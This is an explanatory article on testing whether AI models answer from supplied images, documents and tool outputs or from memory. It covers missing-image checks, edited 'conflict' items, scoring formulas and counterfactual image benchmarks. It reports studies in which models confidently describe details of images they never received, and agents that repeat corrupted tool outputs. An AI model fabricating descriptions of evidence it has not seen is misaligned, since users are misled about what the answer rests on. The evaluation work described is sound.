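# Testing whether a model's answers are driven by the evidence it was given

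## Why a correct answer does not show that the evidence was used

An AI model that answers a question about a photograph, a document or the output of another program can get the answer from that material or from what it learned in training. On most questions both sources lead to the same answer, so a correct answer alone does not show which one the model used.

If a model is shown a photograph of an ordinary dog and asked how many legs it has, it can answer four either by counting the legs or by ignoring the photograph and recalling that dogs have four legs. Testing it on more photographs of ordinary dogs would not show which method it used. Editing a photograph to give the dog a fifth leg would, because counting would then give five and recall would still give four.

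*Stored knowledge* is what a model learned in training and can recall unaided. *Supplied evidence* is the image, document or tool output that the model receives with the question. The *prior answer* is the one that stored knowledge gives, and the *evidence answer* is the one that the supplied evidence supports. For the edited picture of the five-legged dog, the prior answer is four and the evidence answer is five. A *conflict item* is a question whose evidence someone has edited so that the two answers differ.

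Supplied evidence comes in several forms. A *vision-language model* is a language model that also takes images as input. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a widespread design in which the system turns the image into tokens, the small units that a language model processes, and gives the language model these tokens along with the question. The language model has usually already learned from a great deal of text, so it has plenty of stored knowledge about subjects such as dogs. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search system fetches relevant documents and the model answers with them in its input. In *tool use*, the model calls a program such as a calculator or a database and receives the output before it answers. A clinic that submits a patient's X-ray wants an answer about that X-ray, and an answer about what such X-rays usually show may be wrong for this patient.

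### Asking again without the evidence

The simplest check is to ask the same questions without the evidence. If accuracy falls sharply, the questions required the evidence. If it hardly changes, the model can answer them from their wording and from stored knowledge.

In March 2026 Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, applied this check to four leading models of the time: GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They used six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with known answers. VQA-RAD covers radiology, MicroVQA microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM general medicine, while MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME cover academic subjects and video. Each model answered the questions once with the images and once without them. The prompt stayed the same in both runs, including its references to an image, so nothing in it announced that the image was missing.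 The researchers then computed a *mirage-score* for each pairing of a model with a benchmark:

mirage-score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

A model that answers 80% of questions correctly with images and 60% without them has a mirage-score of 75%, which is the share of its accuracy that it keeps without the images. The four models' average scores across the six benchmarks were 70–80%. The benchmarks' average scores across the models ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

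Asadi and colleagues also state that, in every pairing, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that the images added. That amounts to a mirage-score above 50% everywhere. For three of the models and three of the benchmarks they give enough figures to work out the scores:

| Benchmark | Model | Correct without images | Correct with images | Mirage-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
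| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |

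Gemini-3-Pro falls below 50% on two of the three benchmarks, so the claim about every pairing does not fit the paper's counts. The counts still support the broader finding that all three models answered between a third and a half of the questions correctly without any visual input.

The models also seldom objected that an image was missing. In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked a wider group of models 200 questions about non-existent images, with no further instructions, and had GPT-5 judge whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. One supplied the number of a Texas licence plate. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models confidently described such details 90–100% of the time. Across 28 text-only runs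 in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), only 9.2% of responses acknowledged that a necessary image was missing. In *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), Miah, Haque and colleagues found that 14 models answered without relevant visual evidence between 57.3% and 75.0% of the time. A detailed description of an image is therefore poor proof that the image contributed to the answer.

How a model manages without the image is less clear. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy on all three benchmarks they tried was lower than when they left the image out without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the added instruction in 23 subject categories and worse in five. They infer that a model answering as if an image were present uses patterns in the questions that it does not use when told to guess. The comparison is imperfect because the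 added instruction also asked for a written reason. Still, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess in order to find questions that can be answered without the image may miss many of them.

The same researchers then trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed every large multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows how much the wording of these questions reveals about the answers. It doesn't measure medical skill, because the model had learned the benchmark's question style and the radiologists had not.

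### Allowing for lucky guesses

The mirage-score does not correct for lucky guesses, which matters most when questions offer few options. The VQA-RAD questions in the study call for yes or no, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scored 75% on such questions with the image and could only guess without it would still have a mirage-score of 67%.

Kang and colleagues tested 20 models on 960 two-option questions, where chance is 50%. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 94% with the image and from 49% to 60% without it. GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the image and 54.3% without it, which is barely above chance. The raw ratio of the two scores, 61%, therefore makes its reliance on text look heavier than it was.

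Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the chance level before dividing:

corrected ratio = (accuracy without images − chance) ÷ (accuracy with images − chance)

For GPT-6-Luna this gives 4.3 ÷ 38.4, or about 11%. The correction can also change how benchmarks compare. With a small open model, Ye and colleagues found raw ratios of 0.83 for BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 0.85 for the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. After correction, the ratios were 0.27 and 0.66. The raw ratios were close only because guessing contributed so much to BLINK's.

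Benchmarks still differ widely where guessing plays little part. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial and open models on questions from ten domains. On DocVQA, which asks mostly open-ended questions about scanned documents, average accuracy was 12% without the image and 89% with it. On MicroVQA, it was 57% without the image and 60% with it. GPT-5.5 mostly returned empty answers, so the averages largely reflect the other four models, but a gap this large does not depend on one model. A model cannot guess the total on an invoice it has not seen, but a question about a microscopy experiment may contain enough background to point to the answer.

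Chance also complicates B-Clean, the filter that Asadi and colleagues propose as a remedy, which deletes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, it left 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks. If three models guessed independently among four options, the filter would delete about 58% of the questions, since the chance that all three miss is (3/4)³, or 42%. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule with their five models and flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with the 70% expected from pure guessing. The share of questions deleted is therefore a poor measure of how many can be worked out without the image.

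The filter also had the side effect of lowering GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with images from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A likely reason is that the filter keeps questions the model tends to answer wrongly without the image. If seeing the image doesn't change those answers, the model scores below chance.

### What the check leaves open

Removing the evidence measures how answerable the questions are without it, for the models tested. If models do nearly as well without images, a high score on that benchmark does not show that they can use images, and a developer should not advertise it as if it did. *To See or To Please* (2026) gives a related reason for caution about accuracy figures, reporting that models with similar accuracy, between 66.9% and 75.8%, depended on the image to very different degrees.

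A model that answers correctly without the image may still use the image when it is present, because removing the image changes the input and may change how the model behaves. Suppose one model always counts the legs when there is a picture and answers from memory when there is none, while a second model answers from memory in both cases. On ordinary dogs, each scores 100% with the picture and 100% without it, so both have a mirage-score of 100%. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this limit: "We do not claim that models never use images". *Mirage Probes* (2026) likewise holds that the output alone is not enough to tell whether a model relied on text when an image was present. It labels such cases by comparing answers with and without the image, and treats the label only as a proxy.

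A large drop in accuracy when the evidence is removed is more informative, but it also has limits. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), restoring the image raised accuracy by 16 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model. Such gains show that the image affects some answers, but not which ones. A model can use images on most questions and still ignore them when it can answer confidently from memory. A drop also does not show that the model used all of the evidence. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 32,688 multi-image questions and found that 24.2% can be answered from one image or from the question alone. Only 3.0% can be answered from the question alone, so a test that hides every image would miss most of the 24.2%. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that replacing the image with a plain grey one can also give misleading results.

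Training will probably sometimes produce models that neglect the image. The usual training loss penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the lowest possible loss for a model that ignores the image exceeds the lowest possible loss for any model by exactly *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*), the conditional mutual information. This is how much the image *V* reveals about the answer *A* to someone who already knows the question *Q*. It is close to zero when the question is how many legs an ordinary dog has, so training on such examples hardly favours a model that counts the legs over one that recalls the usual number.

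Ye and colleagues trained a model on geometry problems by rewarding correct answers, but replaced every training image with a blank grey canvas. When tested with real images, the model improved 52% as much as it did when trained on the real images. A larger version improved 78% as much. The gains mostly disappeared when the test images were removed. Much of the improvement therefore came from training without real images, even though the models needed images at test time to show it.

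### Evidence that can tell the two explanations apart

Bayes' rule states how far an observation should shift belief between two explanations. In its odds form, for explanations *H*₁ and *H*₂ and an observation *E*, it reads:

P(*H*₁ | *E*) ÷ P(*H*₂ | *E*) = [P(*H*₁) ÷ P(*H*₂)] × [P(*E* | *H*₁) ÷ P(*E* | *H*₂)]

The odds after the observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the observation is under the first explanation than under the second.

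Let *H*₁ be that the model counts the legs in the picture and *H*₂ that it recalls the usual number. If the dog has four legs, the answer "four" is almost certain under both hypotheses, so the multiplier is about one and the odds of *H*₁ against *H*₂ barely change. Now suppose the dog has five legs, and the model answers "five" with probability 0.9 if it counts and 0.01 if it recalls. With these invented figures, the answer "five" multiplies the odds by 90. In general, a question helps only if the two explanations predict different answers to it.

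### From balanced pairs to conflict tests

Researchers began to build questions with this property about a decade ago, for models far weaker than today's. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had people alter clipart scenes so that the answer to a yes-or-no question about each scene flipped. Clipart was easy to alter this way, but at the time nobody could edit the content of photographs finely enough.

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) solved the problem for photographs by finding existing ones that changed the answer. They worked with VQA, then a leading collection of questions about images, and showed that its answers were often predictable from a question's first words. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". A program that answered "yes" to every question starting "Do you see a" would have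 been right 87% of the time. For each question, the researchers showed paid workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph.

A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both photographs in such a pair, so it must get at least one wrong. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) confirms this on current models. On two-option questions with opposite correct answers, four models that received no image scored exactly 50% and never got both members of a pair right. In 2016, every score was lower on the balanced collection. The score of that year's VQA competition winner, trained on the original data, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and the score of a model with no access to images fell from 48.2% to 41.4%.

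Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) did similar work on text in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They asked experts to make small changes to existing test questions, usually so that the correct answer changed. In a film review, for example, the experts turned a few phrases of disappointment into praise and left the rest unchanged. Across ten datasets, one of which paired sentences with photographs, performance fell by up to 25%. The researchers also introduced a stricter measure, consistency, which credits a model only if it answers every version of a question correctly. They acknowledge that the method has only "negative predictive power", meaning that it can expose a fault but cannot guarantee that a model that succeeds on the few variants someone has written will succeed on others.

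The workers building balanced pairs could find no suitable second photograph for 22% of the VQA questions, often because the question was about something that rarely varies. In the researchers' example, a question about the colour of a banana, every banana in the similar photographs was yellow. Stored knowledge is strongest on these questions, and a model has the least need to look at the photograph. Conflict tests can cover them by editing the evidence instead of searching for it, for example by making the banana blue or giving a dog five legs.

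## How a conflict test is built and scored

A *matched pair* consists of two items with the same question, one with the original evidence and the other, called the conflict item, with evidence edited to support a different answer. Building a conflict item takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can make a model that used the evidence appear to have relied on memory, or the reverse.

### Choosing a fact that the model knows

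Researchers begin with a question that has a strong prior answer, because otherwise the edited evidence has nothing to contradict. For images, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses parts whose usual number is common knowledge, such as a cat's tail or a car's wheels. It keeps most of the numbers small because vision-language models count less accurately as numbers grow. When a model miscounts the legs of a five-legged dog, memory is a likely cause, but a miscount of a centipede's legs may just be a counting error.

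Conflict tests that use documents usually rely on questions whose answer is a name, a date or a number. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) used software to find such answers in existing question sets, so that a program could replace them automatically. This limits which questions the test can cover. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) built 99,094 items in a similar way. In 64% of the discarded cases, the software could not match the answer to a name, often because the answer was a descriptive phrase or a yes or no.

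A conflict test for tool outputs needs a task that the model can often do without the tool. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested *agents*, models that decide when to call a tool. The agents answered factual questions with a web search, did arithmetic with a program that runs code, and summarised documents with a sub-agent, a second language model that reports on each document. As a comparison group, a third of the documents were papers published after every model's training data ended, so no model could have learned their contents.

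The next step is to confirm that the model holds the prior answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked each model a question without any document and had it explain its answer. They then gave the model its own explanation as evidence and asked again. In one question set, GPT-4 changed its answer on 3.9% of the questions and Vicuna-33B, an open model, on 16.6%. They dropped those questions because they reasoned that the model did not hold the answer firmly. They kept questions on which the model firmly held a wrong answer, since a false belief is also stored knowledge. For example, one model named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, so the passage that contradicted it named the right one.

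A single correct answer may be a lucky guess, so Yang and colleagues asked each question three times without the tool and treated it as known if at least two answers were correct. A model with a 20% chance of answering correctly on each attempt passes this check about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104), compared with 20% for a single attempt.

Other researchers ask the question with the original evidence instead. A correct answer then shows that the model can handle the question, but not that it knew the answer before reading the evidence. This matters in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, where Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited scientific papers and asked about their details. A model with no stored answer to such a question can't rely on memory, so including many of these questions makes reliance on memory look rarer. Xu and colleagues also measured how strongly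 the model favoured the original answer before it saw any document, and reported results separately for weak and strong preferences.

### Editing the decisive detail

The edit should change only the detail that determines the answer. Alzahrani and colleagues had an image generator produce a realistic picture, then asked it to change one count while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background.

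Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, also used generated images, but for brain scans they found a more exact method. An MRI scanner can image the same slice of a brain with different settings, which change how bright each tissue appears. The researchers took two such scans of one slice and replaced the tumour in the first with the same region from the second:

edited scan = (1 − *M*) × first scan + *M* × second scan

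Here *M* is 1 inside the tumour and 0 elsewhere, so every pixel outside the tumour stays the same. The model has to detect that the tumour region does not match the rest. On average, models answered only 53% of these questions correctly with unedited scans, so some of their errors on the edited scans probably reflect trouble with MRI images in general.

Documents need more care because they often state a fact more than once. If an edit changes a gain of 4.2 points to 2.4 in a paper's results section but leaves 4.2 in a later sentence, a model that answers 4.2 may have read it there. Xu and colleagues identify the statement that determines the answer and the sentences that refer to it or depend on it, then change them all consistently. They replace a method with another method, a number with another in the same unit, or "improves" with "degrades". They leave the question, headings, citations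 and unrelated paragraphs unchanged.

When an agent uses tools, the researcher cannot prepare all of their output in advance, because the agent chooses its own search terms and writes its own code. So Yang and colleagues alter the output before it reaches the agent. For each search question, they choose a false answer beforehand and have a language model write it into the results, so repeated searches support the same false answer. They vary how believable the false answer is. When the question asks who the German chancellor is, the false answer may be Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor; Teslan Fengrave, an invented person; or the number 11, the answer to a different question. They also replace a main claim in the sub-agent's summaries with a false one.

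For the code-running tool, they replace every number *o* that the program prints with a corrupted number *o*′:

*o*′ = *s* × *o* × *r*  or  *o*′ = *s* × *o* ÷ *r*,  where *r* = 1 + *p*/100

*p* sets the size of the error, and *s* is either 1 or −1. If the program prints 250 and *p* is 10, the agent sees 275, 227.3, −275 or −227.3. *p* lies between 1 and 100 in the milder condition, and between 101 and 10,000 in the harsher one. If the program also prints its input numbers, those change too, which may alert the agent to the fault.

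### Swapping a name or writing a new passage

Longpre and colleagues edit a passage by replacing one name with another wherever it occurs and leaving the rest unchanged. For example, "The United States declared war on Germany" becomes "The United States declared war on Taiwan". This method takes little work and makes the original and edited passages easy to compare, but the surrounding text was about Germany and may still suggest Germany to the model.

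Replacing a name in a passage can leave clues to the original answer. In an example from Xie and colleagues, London replaces Washington, D.C. in a sentence about the American capital, which then places the Washington Monument in London. ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. In one of Ju and colleagues' items, the actor David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the baseball team becomes the Amritsar White Sox. A model that answers "Chicago" may have worked it out from the word Illinois. When the passage still partly supports the original answer, giving that answer doesn't show that the model ignored the passage.

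To avoid leaving clues to the original answer, Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the new answer instead of swapping names in an existing one. For the capital of the Kingdom of France, it wrote a paragraph about a city called Néma, with a royal palace and the seat of government, and nothing in the paragraph suggests Paris. Models followed such passages much more readily than passages with swapped names.

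Coherence may not be the only reason, since the paragraph on Néma also cites an official government website, while the passage on Paris cites no source. A passage written from scratch can differ from the original in length, tone and apparent authority, any of which might sway a model. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) found that for yes-or-no questions, a statement shifted models' answers more when it began with "Definitely".

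Xu and colleagues' method falls between the two. It removes contradictions near the edit but leaves most of the document unchanged, so the original and edited versions remain easy to compare. None of these methods produces the kind of text a search system would normally find. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, cautions that artificial test sets overstate the effect of such conflicts, which are rare in retrieved text.

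### Checking the edited evidence

A conflict item is fair only if the edited evidence supports exactly one answer and a person can find that answer. Alzahrani and colleagues inspected every pair of images by hand and regenerated those that failed. They showed each image for a few seconds to 25 people and took the majority answer, which was correct for 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the edited ones. A single viewer may do worse than a majority of 25, but the small difference shows that the edits did not make the images much harder to read.

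Longpre and colleagues read 80–100 passages of each kind, the originals and those with the answer replaced by a random name of the same type, and marked the words that answered the question. They chose the expected answer in 91% of the original passages and 82% of the altered ones. A model that loses nine points after the swap therefore need not be relying on memory, because a careful reader would lose about as many.

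Software can do part of the checking. Xie and colleagues used a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and kept only passages that supported their intended answers. Xu and colleagues run checks for leftover support for the original answer and for new contradictions. People then review every test pair before testing any model on it. If researchers find that a pair is ambiguous after testing has begun, they discard it, which prevents them from adjusting items based on the results.

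Simple software checks can miss serious faults. Ju and colleagues took 200 random items from one of their two sources and checked, among other things, whether the new name was present and the old one gone. All 200 passed, but the checks did not test whether the passages made sense. In an example the paper prints from the other source, the item's new answer is Sri Lanka, but the text still gives the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives.

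### Control versions

An edit changes the wording of a document as well as the answer it supports, so a model might respond differently for reasons unrelated to the conflict. Xu and colleagues prepare three further versions of each document to test for this:

| Version | What changes | Correct response | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The decisive passage has new wording but the same facts | The original answer | That any rewording upsets the model |
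| Deletion | The decisive passage and the sentences tied to it are missing | That the document does not contain enough information | That the model would have given the same answer without the passage |
| Irrelevant insertion | The document gains paragraphs on a similar topic from another paper, matched in length | The original answer | That extra text distracts the model |

Suppose a model's accuracy falls by 20 points when its documents are changed to support a different answer. If it falls as much when the documents are only paraphrased, the new wording is enough to explain the drop. If paraphrasing makes no difference, the changed answer is the more likely cause. Before the training under study, a small model in Xu and colleagues' experiments scored 49.0% on the original documents, 48.7% on the paraphrases and 44.5% on the documents with a changed answer.

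As a different control, Longpre and colleagues replaced a name with another name for the same person, such as Simon Peter for Saint Peter. Both names are correct, so there is no conflict. The model they trained had answered all these questions correctly before the change, but afterward it still gave a third answer at least 15% of the time. Some of the third answers on real conflict items must therefore have causes other than the conflict.

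For images, a comparable control would be a picture run through the same editing software with its count unchanged. This would show whether traces of editing affect the answer, which Sun and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out. For tools, Yang and colleagues also run each task with the correct output, which shows whether the agent can complete it when the tool works.

### Scores for matched pairs

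A response to a conflict item can be the evidence answer, the prior answer or something else. For *N* matched pairs, this gives four basic scores:

original accuracy = correct answers with the original evidence ÷ *N*

edited accuracy = evidence answers with the edited evidence ÷ *N*

prior-following rate = prior answers with the edited evidence ÷ *N*

other-error rate = all other answers with the edited evidence ÷ *N*

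The last three always add up to 100%. Sun and colleagues report them under similar names, while Alzahrani and colleagues call the prior-following rate "bias". Researchers can also count the pairs in which the model gets both halves right:

pair accuracy = pairs with both answers correct ÷ *N*

This is the consistency measure of Gardner and colleagues applied to two versions of a question.

The *bypass rate*, from Xu and colleagues, considers only questions that the model answered correctly from the original evidence:

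bypass rate = pairs in which the model keeps its correct original answer after the edit ÷ pairs in which its original answer was correct

Longpre and colleagues' *memorization ratio* starts from the same questions but leaves out third answers:

memorization ratio = prior answers ÷ (prior answers + evidence answers)

Leaving third answers out of the ratio can hide large differences between models. The ratio is 50% for a model that gives 40 prior answers and 40 evidence answers, and also for one that gives five of each and 70 third answers.

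### Two models on 100 pairs

Suppose two models answer the same 100 matched pairs. These invented counts show how each responds to the edited evidence, depending on whether it answered correctly from the original:

| Original answer | Answer after the edit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Evidence answer | 44 | 44 |
| Correct | Prior answer | 32 | 12 |
| Correct | Other | 4 | 24 |
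| Wrong | Evidence answer | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Prior answer | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong | Other | 10 | 12 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **100** |

The scores follow from the counts:

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| Edited accuracy | (44 + 6) ÷ 100 = 50% | (44 + 6) ÷ 100 = 50% |
| Pair accuracy | 44 ÷ 100 = 44% | 44 ÷ 100 = 44% |
| Prior-following rate | (32 + 4) ÷ 100 = 36% | (12 + 2) ÷ 100 = 14% |
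| Other-error rate | (4 + 10) ÷ 100 = 14% | (24 + 12) ÷ 100 = 36% |
| Bypass rate | 32 ÷ 80 = 40% | 12 ÷ 80 = 15% |
| Memorization ratio | 32 ÷ (32 + 44) = 42% | 12 ÷ (12 + 44) = 21% |

All three accuracy scores are identical, but the models fail in different ways. When model A is wrong about a five-legged dog, it usually answers four. Model B more often gives some other number, such as six. Its answer has changed with the picture, but the count is wrong. Training model B to rely less on memory would probably help little, since few of its errors come from memory.

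Xu and colleagues found a similar case in practice. Two versions of the same small model, trained in different ways, had nearly the same edited accuracy (39.2% and 38.5%) but different bypass rates (35.8% and 27.2%). The second version kept the original answer less often but was no better at finding the new one.

Bypass rates are harder to compare when models differ in original accuracy. If a third model answered 40 of the 100 questions correctly from the original evidence and kept 16 of those answers, its bypass rate would be 40%, the same as model A's. But it would have kept half as many answers, and its 40 questions might be easier or harder than model A's 80. One solution is to compare the models only on questions that both answered correctly from the original evidence.

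Xu and colleagues measure the effect of training by subtracting the change in original accuracy from the change in edited accuracy. If training raises original accuracy by three points and lowers edited accuracy by five, the result is −8. A negative result means that edited accuracy has dropped relative to original accuracy, which can happen even when both improve.

### Scores for tool outputs

Yang and colleagues use two scores for corrupted tool outputs:

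adoption rate = final answers that contain the corrupted content ÷ cases in which a tool output contained it

override rate = the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool

If an agent receives corrupted content in 100 cases and that content appears in 60 of its final answers, the adoption rate is 60%. If the model can answer 50 of the questions alone and adopts the corrupted content in 20 of those, the override rate is 40%. The other 40 adoptions are on questions the model can't answer alone. They are less surprising, since an agent calls a tool partly to learn things it does not know.

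Both scores exclude cases in which the agent never received the corrupted content, for example because it answered from memory without searching. An agent that often skips the search could therefore have a high adoption rate even if it gives few corrupted answers overall. An answer that repeats the corrupted content counts as adopted even if it includes a warning to the user.

These scores count following the supplied evidence as a failure, whereas document tests usually count it as a success. A model that reports the changed figure in an edited paper raises its edited accuracy, while an agent that reports a changed figure from a calculator raises its adoption rate. Both measures show whether the answer followed the evidence, but not whether it should have.

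### Scores based on probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and evidence can shift these probabilities without changing which answer comes first. Du and colleagues measure the shift. Their *persuasion score* for a context *c*, meaning a piece of text placed before a question *q*, is:

ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σ P(*a* | *c*, *q*) × ln [P(*a* | *c*, *q*) ÷ P(*a* | *q*)]

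The sum runs over all possible answers *a*. P(*a* | *c*, *q*) is the probability of an answer given this context, and P(*a* | *q*) is its average probability across all the contexts in the test. The score is zero if the context leaves the probabilities at their average, and it grows as the context moves them further away. It is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

The *susceptibility score* belongs to the question. It is the average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by how often each occurs:

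χ(*q*) = Σ P(*c*) × ψ(*c*, *q*)

It equals the mutual information between the context and the model's answer, or how much the one reveals about the other.

Suppose a test uses two contexts equally often, one naming Ljubljana as the capital of Slovenia and the other naming Oz. After each, the model gives the named city a probability of 0.9 and the other city 0.1. Each city's average probability is 0.5, so each context has a persuasion score of 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.37 nats. The susceptibility score is also 0.37. Susceptibility would be ln 2, or 0.69, if the context fully determined the answer, and zero if the model gave Ljubljana a probability of 0.9 after both contexts.

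These scores describe individual questions and contexts, whereas the memorization ratio usually sums up a whole test set in one number. They also work when the evidence agrees with stored knowledge. When Du and colleagues compared the two approaches, susceptibility was low, as expected, for questions on which the model nearly always kept its answer, but could be high or low for those on which it often changed its answer. It can be low in the second case because a model that was unsure to begin with can switch answers after only a small shift in its probabilities.

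The persuasion score measures how far the probabilities move but not in which direction, so a context that made the model more certain of the opposite answer could also score highly. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a *targeted persuasion score*, which measures how far a context moves the probabilities towards a chosen answer. Both papers' methods need access to the model's probabilities. To save computing time, Du and colleagues looked only at the first token of each answer, which may not distinguish answers that begin alike, such as New York and New Delhi.

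### How question format changes the scores

Yes-or-no questions rarely get a third answer, so a model that misreads the evidence appears to follow its prior. Models also tend to say yes, which produces the prior answer if the question about a five-legged dog is "Does this dog have four legs?" and the evidence answer if it is "Does this dog have five legs?" Alzahrani and colleagues left out yes-or-no questions for this reason. Du and colleagues' persuasion score also worked less well on them. Contexts that the model followed had significantly higher scores than the others for 59% of open questions, but for only 34% of yes-or-no questions.

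Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but guessing affects every score. If the four options include both the prior answer and the evidence answer, random guessing gives a prior-following rate and an edited accuracy of 25% each. Xie and colleagues offered three options: the model's earlier answer, the new answer and "uncertain". Since the memorization ratio excludes "uncertain" answers, random guessing would give a ratio of 50%. The options may also act as a hint, because listing "five" shows that it is a possible answer.

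Open questions avoid most of these problems, but the responses need more interpretation. A response may mention both answers, which is why Xie and colleagues switched to multiple choice. In Alzahrani and colleagues' test, the format made little difference: average edited accuracy was 49.5% for multiple choice and 46.8% for open questions.

The rest of the prompt can also affect the score. Sun and colleagues' main prompt draws attention to the usual fact before asking about the image, so their prior-following rates may be higher than a neutral prompt would produce. They describe the result as a stress test.

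### How marking changes the scores

Longpre and colleagues counted an answer only if it matched the expected text exactly. They later read 40 responses to swapped passages that this rule had classed as neither the original answer nor the new one. Eight of them did give one of those two answers, but in another form, such as "the astros" for the Houston Astros. Strict matching therefore overstates how often a model gives a third answer. Xu and colleagues reduce the problem by listing accepted variants of each answer and converting units before comparing numbers. They mark a response wrong if it gives both answers without choosing between them.

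A language model can also act as judge. Yang and colleagues' judge agreed with most human labellers in 98.5% of 200 search cases and 94.4% of 126 summary cases. The summary figure leaves out cases in which no two people agreed, which were probably the hardest to judge.

Small judging errors matter most when the true rate is low. Suppose a judge misses 5% of the prior answers and mislabels 5% of the other responses as prior answers. A true prior-following rate of 10% would be measured as 14% (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05), while a true rate of 50% would be measured as 50%.

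Sun and colleagues used a program to mark multiple-choice questions and a language model to judge yes-or-no and open-ended ones. The judge received the question, the response and a description of the correct and prior answers, but not the image, so it could not misread the picture itself. GPT-4o-mini judged the commercial models and the smaller Qwen3-8B judged the open models, so part of any difference between the two groups on the judged questions may come from the judges.

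Researchers must also decide how to treat missing answers. Sun and colleagues exclude failed requests and responses that are still empty after a retry. If a model gives the evidence answer on 40 of 100 conflict items and returns nothing on 20, its edited accuracy is 50% under this rule (40 of 80) and 40% if empty responses count as errors.

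## Images that contradict what is usually true

In the image tests below, the evidence is a picture of something familiar with one unfamiliar detail. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, built from seven kinds of image. The paper first appeared in 2025 and compares five models from that year: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1.

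### Extra legs, stripes and chess pieces

Most of the questions ask for a count, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Some earlier tests put a misleading statement in the question, so an error could have come from either the image or the wording. Vo and colleagues used neutral wording, phrased each question in two ways and showed each image at three sizes. Image size made little difference, and repeating each experiment five times changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

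They first checked that the models knew the usual facts. On 66 ordinary images, all five models identified every subject and gave every usual count correctly. For the optical illusions, the models named each illusion and gave its well-known answer. The edited images produced very different results:

| Images | What the edit changes | Correct answers | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | A bird or mammal gains one leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
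| Car and shoe logos | The number of stripes, circles, points or curves | 6.13% | 92.98% |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | The shapes, so that the usual answer is wrong | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
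| **Average** | | **17.05%** | **75.70%** |

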